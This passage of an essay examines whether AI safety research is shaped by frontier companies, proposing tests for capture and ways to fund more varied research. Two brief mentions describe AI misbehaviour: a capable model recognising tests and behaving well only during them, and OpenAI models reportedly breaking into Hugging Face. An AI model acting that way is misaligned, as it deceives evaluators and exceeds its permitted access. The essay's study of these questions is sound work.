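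The largest disagreement is over what companies and governments could be persuaded or forced to do. Nearly every argument for lab-compatible methods is stronger if developers will build more capable systems whatever anyone says. Most researchers have little power to stop them, so each can reasonably assume that developers will continue. But this assumption could be partly self-fulfilling. If everyone who understands the technology treats a slowdown as unrealistic, few people will work out how to carry one out, and a government that wanted one would find no workable plan.

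## How could capture be told apart from honest agreement?

A researcher who calls a slowdown unrealistic may have picked up that belief from friends at a frontier company, or good evidence may have convinced her, which is honest persuasion. Or she may have no firm view and study monitoring because she has the models and money for little else.

Kwak calls bank regulators' decisions "always overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause could have been enough to produce them. The same may be true of a researcher's choices, so a single career or decision can't show which of the three explanations is right. But the explanations make different predictions about groups of people, and five kinds of test could compare them.

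| Test | Under capture | Under honest persuasion | Under resource limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people before and after they join a company | Views and topics move towards the company's, and may drift back after people leave | Views and topics move, and outsiders who see the same evidence move too | Topics change but views don't, and topics change back when access ends |
| Compare similar people with different funding or access | Company money or contact changes priorities even without new access | Differences shrink once both groups have seen the same results | Access changes topics, whoever provides it |
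| Hide or change the employer's name on a proposal | A company's name raises the score of an identical proposal | The name makes little difference | The name raises scores for feasibility but not for importance |
| Measure how far people identify with the companies | Identification rises with contact and predicts leniency | Views can change without it | Neither changes much |
| Present new evidence | Good news for companies moves opinions more than equally strong bad news | Both kinds of news count equally | Opinions move but the work stays the same |

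Real people will often fit more than one column, so these tests could at best estimate how much each explanation contributes.

### Before and after joining a company

In this invented example, investigators classify all the work that two groups of safety researchers produce over four years. After two years, one group joins frontier companies and the other stays out.

| Invented example | Lab-compatible work before | Lab-compatible work after | Change |
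|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Stayed out | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 40 points | +10 points |

Of the final 40-point gap, 30 points existed before anyone moved, so someone who saw only the final figures might overstate the companies' influence. The people who stayed out also rose by 5 points, perhaps because everyone had better models to experiment on. Subtracting that from the joiners' 15-point rise leaves 10 points associated with moving. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, would suggest here that selection (who joins) matters more than conversion (how people change afterwards).

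The 10-point estimate may be too low, because people may adapt their work before they apply. If the joiners did only 60% lab-compatible work until they began to want a company job, and the others stayed at 40%, the original gap between the groups was 20 points. The job and the prospect of it would then account for another 20 points, twice the first estimate.

The estimate could overstate capture because joiners gain new access. Someone who gets access to an unreleased model can run experiments that were impossible a month earlier, and most of those will be lab-compatible. That could explain all 10 points without any change of opinion. The estimate could also be too low if companies influence the whole field, because they would then have caused part of the comparison group's 5-point rise, which the calculation subtracts.

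Investigators could reduce these problems by starting several years before the move and asking about people's views as well as their projects. They should also follow people who leave. A researcher who loses access and goes back to her old topics was probably responding to resources. If she keeps the company's priorities for a while and then drifts back to her old ones without new evidence, capture becomes more plausible.

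Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used much the same design to study AI researchers in general. They traced 60,701 people through their publications, and 4,751 of them moved into industry. They matched each mover with someone who stayed in academia and had a similar field, publication rate, citation record and career length, then gave that person an artificial moving date. Movers' citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry.

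The study measured citations, so it doesn't show whether movers changed topics. Topic did help predict who moved. In a given year, deep-learning researchers were about 76% more likely to move than others of similar seniority, gender and field. Adjusting for publications, citations and co-authors as well reduced the figure to about 19%. Resources could explain even this pattern, since deep learning needs data and computers that companies have.

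The movers may also be too unusual to match with similar researchers who stayed. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs.

Publications give an incomplete picture of how researchers' work changes after they move to industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that their work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. They may have adopted their employers' agendas, or their employers may have kept the most original work private. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which linked academic publications to employment records, reports that people who move to industry publish less but patent more. A study of safety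 researchers would therefore do better to ask how they spend their time than to rely on their papers.

### Comparing funding and access

Medical researchers have compared company-funded and independent work for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) brought together 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, based on 25 of the papers. At that rate, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, based on 29 papers.

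Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

Company-funded trials might report larger benefits because companies sponsor studies of better products, so a fair comparison needs trials that ask the same question. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined evidence from 2,725 trials, grouped into 264 sets by the question they addressed. Overall, they found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. But trials in which the funder was likely to have influenced the work exaggerated benefits by 12% on average. A study of AI safety should therefore record how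 much influence a funder had on the work as well as who paid.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tightened the comparison further by examining trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. The manufacturer Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved.

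Most of that effect came from publication bias, because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) objects that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money biases results, and that industry influence isn't a distinct form of bias. Selective publication is a clear mechanism, though it can also occur without a company's involvement. In AI safety, company review of staff papers could have a similar effect even if every published result were correct.

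These studies concern the answers that researchers reach. A 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues dealt with which questions they ask, which is closer to the charge against AI safety. It covered 36 studies of three main kinds:

- **Comparisons of topics:** Nineteen studies compared research topics by sponsor at one point in time. Industry tended to favour work on products and activities that it could sell.
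- **Company documents:** Seven used internal records, which showed companies reshaping whole fields by giving priority to topics that supported their legal and policy positions.
- **Surveys and interviews:** Ten asked researchers about their experience. Most were aware that funding could influence their choice of topic.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's team, which found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry focused on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so each project may have been worthwhile, but the pattern still suits companies that sell processed food.

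A comparison at one point in time can't show whether researchers with company ties already agreed with the companies or came to agree later. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some studies have found that working with industry skews university research agendas, while others have found no significant skew. The company documents are better evidence of intent, but no similar collection exists for AI safety.

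Investigators may also put people in the wrong group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties in 42% of the social media papers whose authors had explicitly declared no competing interests. When they checked journal editors' CVs against public records, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding. If a study counted such people as independent, its two groups would look more alike than they are.

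A lottery would be the strongest design. Fellowships such as MATS have far more applicants than places, so a programme could randomly assign equally strong candidates to receive a company mentor and grant, access to advanced models through a government institute, both, or neither. The groups would be alike on average at the start, so selection would be an unlikely explanation for later differences between them. If access alone changed people's topics, resource limits would be the likely reason. If the company mentor and grant changed their priorities without extra access, the investigators would still have to check whether the mentor had persuaded them with good arguments.

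### Hiding the employer's name

Status is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can change the name on a proposal and nothing else. In a similar experiment in medicine in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues wrote summaries of invented drug trials, labelled them at random with different funding sources, and asked doctors to judge them. Oostrom cites the experiment as evidence that doctors discount company-funded trials. Safety researchers might react to the name "Anthropic" with admiration or suspicion, and an average score could hide both reactions.

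A higher score for a company's proposal isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since a company team may be better able to finish a project that needs an unreleased model. Scoring feasibility and importance separately would help reveal bias, because a team's employer has little bearing on how much a problem matters.

The larger difficulty is that experts disagree so much about research quality. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, an independent research centre. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and four researchers scored each from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. By their first scores, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

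Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers made after a discussion and reported strong confidence in. The 77% estimate is for the 92 pairs in the final test, where the researcher's scores for the two proposals also had to differ by at least two points. So 77% is roughly how often experts agree when one of them sees a clear winner, and agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals is much lower.

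A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal. That figure is right, since they spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing for every 15 proposals. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, so more time would probably prevent some mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely, and 21% came from how people weighed importance, tractability and novelty. Both capture and honest differences of opinion could affect these judgments.

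With this much noise, an experiment on employers' names would have to be large. If a company's name raised the share of reviewers choosing a proposal from 50% to 55%, an experimenter would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Hiding names also doesn't correct for an outlook that all the reviewers share. *TASTE* derived its proposals from 93 that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship. They covered control, oversight and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Reviewers could agree perfectly about such proposals and still be wrong to neglect limits on AI development. A test for capture would need to include proposals on those limits, written with equal care.

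### Measuring identification

The questions in the survey of Dutch bank supervisors would be easy to adapt. AI safety researchers could rate their agreement with "When I talk about frontier AI companies, I usually say 'we'", or say whether criticism of the companies feels like a personal insult. The new survey should ask the same about effective altruism and about safety research as a profession, to see which identity best predicts a researcher's views.

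Such a study would also need a better measure of performance than the Dutch supervisors' self-ratings. Investigators could write a fictional risk report with several planted errors, so that there are known errors to find, as in the study of SEC accountants. They could then put different companies' names on the report at random and count how many errors each participant finds. If capture is occurring, participants should miss more errors when the report is attributed to a company they identify with.

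A researcher may start to identify with a company, and to say "we" when talking about it, only after good evidence has persuaded them that its work is valuable. Repeating the survey before and after people join would show whether their views or their identification changed first.

Surveys may miss influence that people haven't noticed in themselves, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns. A high score is also not misconduct, since someone who says "we" and finds every planted error is doing the job well. The SSRC, an American social science organisation, lists unclear norms about when influence is "undue" among the reasons that capture is hard to study.

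### Evidence in both directions

People who have reached a view honestly should be willing to give it up for the same kind of reason that led them to it. To test this, investigators could ask researchers to say in advance how much a particular result should count, then see whether they give it that weight once the result is known.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a monitoring method will work on much more capable models. She agrees that a certain good result is twice as likely if the method will work as it is if the method won't. If she sees that result, her odds should double from 3:2 to 3:1, which is a 75% chance. An equally strong bad result should halve her odds to 3:4, or about 43%. If the good result takes her to 75% but the bad one takes her only to 55%, she has given the bad result much less weight than she said she would.

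One researcher judging an unwelcome study more harshly than a welcome one proves little, because she may have found a real flaw in it. The same pattern among many company researchers, across results for and against company methods, would be harder to explain that way. Investigators should also test the companies' critics, who may be just as quick to dismiss favourable results. Investigators should then check what researchers work on afterwards, since someone may accept that a method is failing but keep working on it because her grant pays for nothing else.

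Another approach is to watch whether outside researchers follow when a company changes its priorities, as Google DeepMind did with interpretability in late 2025. If they followed without seeing new evidence, they may have been copying the company. But they could also have reasonably guessed that it had unpublished discouraging results, so investigators would need to ask them why they followed.

### What existing data would allow

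A rough before-and-after study could start now. Public databases record authors' employers, and Strauss and colleagues have already identified safety papers from companies and universities. The sample would be small, though. Strauss and colleagues' data contain the equivalent of 438 university papers and 255 company papers, counted by share of authorship. If 8% of safety authors moved into industry, as in Jurowetzki and colleagues' wider sample, a thousand authors would include only about 80 movers, and some of them would have published nothing after the move.

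*Expert Survey* collected ratings of research areas from people in universities, companies and civil society, so its organisers could check whether company staff favoured different areas. The comparison would be crude, because only about one in ten invitees took part, participants chose which areas to rate, and just three rated the importance of the top-ranked area.

Baig and colleagues offer their proposals and ratings to safety researchers on request. An experimenter could add employers' names to the proposals at random and recruit new reviewers to rate them. Fellowship programmes could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, if they kept good records and the applicants agreed. The tests of identification and of responses to evidence would need new surveys. These should begin before people accept a company job, because nobody can reliably reconstruct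 their earlier beliefs afterwards.

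## What would a more varied set of research approaches look like?

A research field can gain from spreading its effort across several methods even if everyone in it is right about which one is best. Funders can therefore back other approaches without first proving that AI companies have captured safety research, but they need some reason to think those approaches could work and wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the favoured one.

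### Why back a weaker method?

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. The photographs give any one chemist a better chance, so every chemist uses them, and they "are still working on the problem." Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if a few had built models.

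Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right.

How many people should work on the weaker method depends on how much each additional person adds. In an invented example, 100 safety researchers are divided between two methods. If *n* people work on method A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)). With the same number of people, method B succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)). Each additional person raises a method's probability of success by less than the one before, and the probabilities approach limits of 0.6 and 0.3.

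If all 100 people work on A, the chance of success is about 60%. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, A's chance falls only to 57%, while B has a 26% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.43 × 0.74), or about 68%. The last 40 people therefore add only about 3 percentage points to the chance of success if they work on A, but 11 if they work on B.

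The gain depends heavily on B's prospects and on whether the two methods fail together.

| Assumption | All 100 on A | 60 on A, 40 on B |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of the methods can succeed | 60% | 83% |
| The methods succeed or fail independently | 60% | 68% |
| Independent, but B's ceiling is 2% | 60% | 58% |
| B can succeed only if A does | 60% | 57% |

Kitcher makes the first assumption to simplify the algebra, and it is the most favourable to variety. If the methods are independent, the 60/40 split does worse than putting everyone on A when B's ceiling is below about 7%. With the original ceilings, a field of fewer than about 25 people should also put everyone on A.

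In AI safety, methods that look different may share a weakness. If a capable model can recognise tests and behave well during them, every method that relies on such tests could fail at once, and studying ten of them would add less variety than it seems. Limits on development would be more likely to fail for political reasons. A visible failure of technical safeguards might even make governments more willing to impose limits, which would bring these two approaches closer to the first row of the table.

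The comparison with chemistry fails in one respect, because Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. A safety method might seem to work until it fails with a more capable model, and companies might ignore a method that does work.

Kitcher also asks how a community could reach a good split without anyone directing it, and finds that selfish researchers may do better than high-minded ones. If they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, each person's chance shrinks as a method gets crowded, so some will leave it. With the figures above, the split would settle at 72 to 28, and the field would still have about a 68% chance of success.

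Company jobs weaken this pull towards less crowded problems. A researcher's salary doesn't shrink when more people use the same method, and the hiring managers MATS interviewed mostly wanted people for existing agendas. Some methods also produce nothing until enough people work on them, so one person who switches will achieve little. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole team may solve this problem. This gives AI safety funders a reason to support teams as well as isolated dissenters.

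Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave, according to the summary of their criticism on the research page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher admits that real scientists have only a rough sense of each method's chances. The example is therefore a good reason to consider funding a second method, but no funder could use it to set a budget.

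### How long should the variety last?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulations to study groups of scientists choosing between two methods. The scientists didn't know how often each method succeeded, so each used the one that looked better so far, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups in which everybody saw everybody else's results were more likely to settle on the worse method than less connected groups. A run of bad luck could turn the whole group against the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

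Zollman illustrates this with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was correct, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for their work on it. Other philosophers dispute whether the ulcer case fits the model.

Stubbornness can also preserve variety. In well-connected groups, scientists with strong initial beliefs kept both methods in use for longer and did better as a result. But when scientists were stubborn and also saw few of their colleagues' results, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Variety helps if it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions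 work this way.

AI safety researchers share offices, friends and forums, so they could easily give up on an approach together after one disappointing result. That could happen to interpretability as well as to theory. Sharing results more slowly might prevent this, but the delay would be harmful if dangerous systems are only a few years away. A funder could instead commit to funding a small team for a fixed period and agree in advance what evidence would end or extend the grant. This is harder for methods aimed at systems that don't exist yet, because the decisive test may not be possible until after the grant ends.

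### Remedies from bank regulation

Kwak suggests several ways to reduce cultural capture among regulators, and research funders could adapt most of them.

Outside review might have made bank regulators pay more attention to Robert Shiller's research on housing bubbles. An AI safety funder could send some proposals to experts in medicine or arms control. This would cost little, but it would delay grants, and outsiders may reject good ideas because they don't know the field. Economists at Jackson Hole largely dismissed Raghuram Rajan's 2005 warning about financial risk, which suggests that outside reviewers also need some power over the decision.

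Kwak also suggests recruiting people from varied backgrounds, and AI safety could start with people from AI ethics. Both fields study how to explain what opaque models do and how people can supervise them. Roytburg and Miller propose that the two fields share research programmes and places to publish. They also show that the existing links are fragile. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the proportion of collaborations within a single group rose from 83% to 90%.

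Collaboration would require people to work through disagreements. Some ethics researchers think concern about extinction diverts money from people AI already harms. Engineers complain that they can't easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model.

Kwak also suggests appointing devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view. In one experiment he cites, people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Doing so removed their self-serving bias and made it easier for them to settle. A safety funder could pay someone to write the strongest case for proposals it was about to reject, such as research on a cap on computing power. But the experiment concerned legal disputes, and colleagues may learn to ignore an advocate who has been assigned to disagree.

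The most ambitious idea on the list is *tripartism*, which gives a public-interest group full access to the regulatory process and the right to take action when a company breaks the rules. Competition between several such groups should make them harder to capture. Embedded evaluators have some of this access but no power to enforce the rules. In research, the nearest equivalent might be giving consumer groups, patients or trade unions votes on the panels that choose projects.

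Without their own technical staff, these groups would have to rely on company experts to explain the proposals. Wei and colleagues recommend helping civil society build technical expertise and giving it more access to policymaking. Both are needed, because a consumer group can't do much with a vote on a subject it doesn't understand.

Kwak doubts that such measures would be enough. An official who sides with an industry for money might accept a better offer from someone else. But an official who has adopted the industry's ideas because of their prestige may not know why they hold them, so neither money nor argument will easily change their mind.

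### Public money

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. About £27 million went to 60 projects in eight countries. Their subjects, which OpenAI says include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, are more varied than in most of the field.

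OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, about a fifth of the total, and the UK AI Security Institute also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers. OpenAI says its contribution has no influence on the selection process and only pays for additional projects that the fund has already vetted.

If that is accurate, OpenAI can't pick scientists whose methods suit it, as the company did in Holman and Bruner's model. But this safeguard wouldn't help if the people choosing already shared the companies' priorities. A fund for alignment research is also unlikely to pay for research on whether to build a system at all. The first projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results.

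ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, supports more unusual work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification and on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Other teams study how the resulting systems would fit into society. Companies have less reason to fund this work than to fund a better chatbot filter, because any product may be many years away.

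Governments can depend on AI companies too. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. The help may be valuable, but a laboratory that relies on two companies for its equipment or models will have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

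### Computing power and access to models

More money for universities won't close the gap in computing power. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes British funding for two university AI laboratories under a strategy based on the premise that the country can't outspend big technology companies. Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol let academics run larger experiments than their departments could afford, but they are far smaller than the companies' machines.

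For many projects, such as interpretability work on downloadable models, this is enough. But outsiders who want to check a claim about an unreleased model also need access to that model.

A law could guarantee that access. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. A similar law for AI could require companies to let qualified outsiders test a model before release. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if their results embarrassed a company.

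Companies would object that each person given access could leak or steal the model. They could reduce this risk by running outsiders' code on their own computers and returning only the results, but the outsiders would then have to trust the companies to run it properly. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies for access, and a regulator that consulted only established safety researchers might exclude the people with the most unfamiliar ideas. The European rules on data access took full effect only in late 2025, so they have a short record.

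### Funders without a stake

Funders with no shares in AI companies may soon provide a smaller part of the field's money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of philanthropy at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock-market listings.

Stan also gives the example of Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood Research, a group that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's main donor invested in Anthropic, so the example shows that a funder with company ties can support work that embarrasses an AI company, although OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

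Apart from any bias, money tied to AI companies is risky for the groups that depend on it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted put the chance at 10% or more. Chen suspects that two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, both have much of their wealth in AI. A group that gets 70% of its budget from such donors would lose 56% of that budget if their giving also fell by 80%. Groups pursuing very different ideas would face cuts at the same time.

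A funder that gives away its profits from AI companies still has a stake in how well they do. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive some of the equity Coefficient Giving holds. Nobody gets rich from this arrangement, but the charity can buy more mosquito nets if the AI companies do well. To avoid this conflict of interest, a funder would have to sell its shares before deciding on grants and risk missing later gains.

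Disclosure is much cheaper. If researchers list their funders, past employers and shareholdings, readers can decide how much to trust their conclusions. However, journals can't rely on people to report everything, as shown by the social media researchers who declared no competing interests despite company ties. Disclosure also doesn't fund neglected work.

Registering company safety projects in advance, as medical researchers do with trials, might do more. The register would show which projects never led to a publication. Companies would probably want to keep some entries confidential for a time, because competitors could learn from the title alone what they were working on.

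### Different technical bets

Some non-profits are pursuing methods that frontier companies have not made central to their work. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that a statement is true without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it to check an AI agent by having it estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm. Software would block the action if that chance was too high.

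With a system built only to predict, developers would not have to give an agent the right goals, but the system's estimates would have to be reliable in situations unlike those in its training data. Developers would also need to show that the system would not learn to pursue goals anyway. LawZero has not yet shown that this approach works at the scale of the best commercial models.

LawZero is only partly independent. Its early donors included Tallinn and Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), so it differs more from other safety groups in its research than in its funding. Its research could also turn out to be compatible with AI companies' plans, since a company might use Scientist AI as one more safeguard while continuing to build more capable agents.

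A newer non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), draws on cryptography. Cryptographers define exactly what it means for a code to be secure, then try to prove that a particular design meets the definition. RESI wants to do the same for AI, so that people can analyse a system's guarantees before anyone uses it. It argues that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent.

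Even a proof that nobody can meet a certain definition of safety could be useful, because it would give developers a reason to stop promising to meet it. As with other formal verification, the hard part is defining harm, and a proof about the wrong definition could give false confidence.

Both groups bring in people and ideas that a hiring manager looking for fast experiments might pass over. Coefficient Giving is also looking for new organisations, and its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on critical problems that "no one owns". This could widen the field, though the funder's view of which problems are critical will still affect which founders it supports.

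### What variety costs

People who keep their distance from companies will know less about what happens inside them. An independent team could spend a year studying a fault that company engineers had already fixed. Kwak similarly argues that close relationships between regulators and an industry can help both sides share information. He thinks removing the human side of those contacts would probably be undesirable, even if it were possible.

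This is a good argument against keeping everyone out of the companies. Some researchers could work inside the companies while others never depend on the companies' goodwill, just as Kitcher's chemists could divide themselves between two methods. The outsiders would make some mistakes through ignorance, but they would be less likely to share the insiders' mistakes.

Variety can also waste money on weak research. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue that seeking out novel approaches may not be the best way to make discoveries. A proposal may be unusual because experts have already seen why it won't work. In the worked example, moving 40 people to a method with a 2% ceiling made the field slightly worse off, and a real funder can't know the ceiling in advance.

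In the *TASTE* experiment, reviewers often disagreed about proposals, even within familiar subjects. When reviewers disagree this much, a partial lottery may be fairer than a ranking and fund more varied work. A panel would reject the clearly bad proposals, fund any outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy has used this kind of lottery for small research grants since 2022. The method still depends on a competent panel, and it can't select ideas that nobody submits.

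Retraining is another difficulty. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* discusses how hard it is in practice to move scientists from one method to another, and concludes that training and recruitment deserve more attention. An expert in interpretability might need years to become equally good at designing a treaty on computing power. It would be easier to expose newcomers to several approaches before they specialise, perhaps by giving fellows a short project with each of two mentors who disagree. The fellows would finish less work, and some employers might prefer a candidate with one completed paper.

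New funders may also favour a narrow range of research. A government may prefer research on national security or projects likely to produce results before an election. Philanthropists can be just as narrow. Transformer warns that research in the field "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely", and attributes this to a small, close-knit community as well as to the companies.

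Several funders with different aims would probably serve the field better than one large public fund. But funders that ask the same experts for advice will tend to choose the same projects, so they would also need different reviewers.
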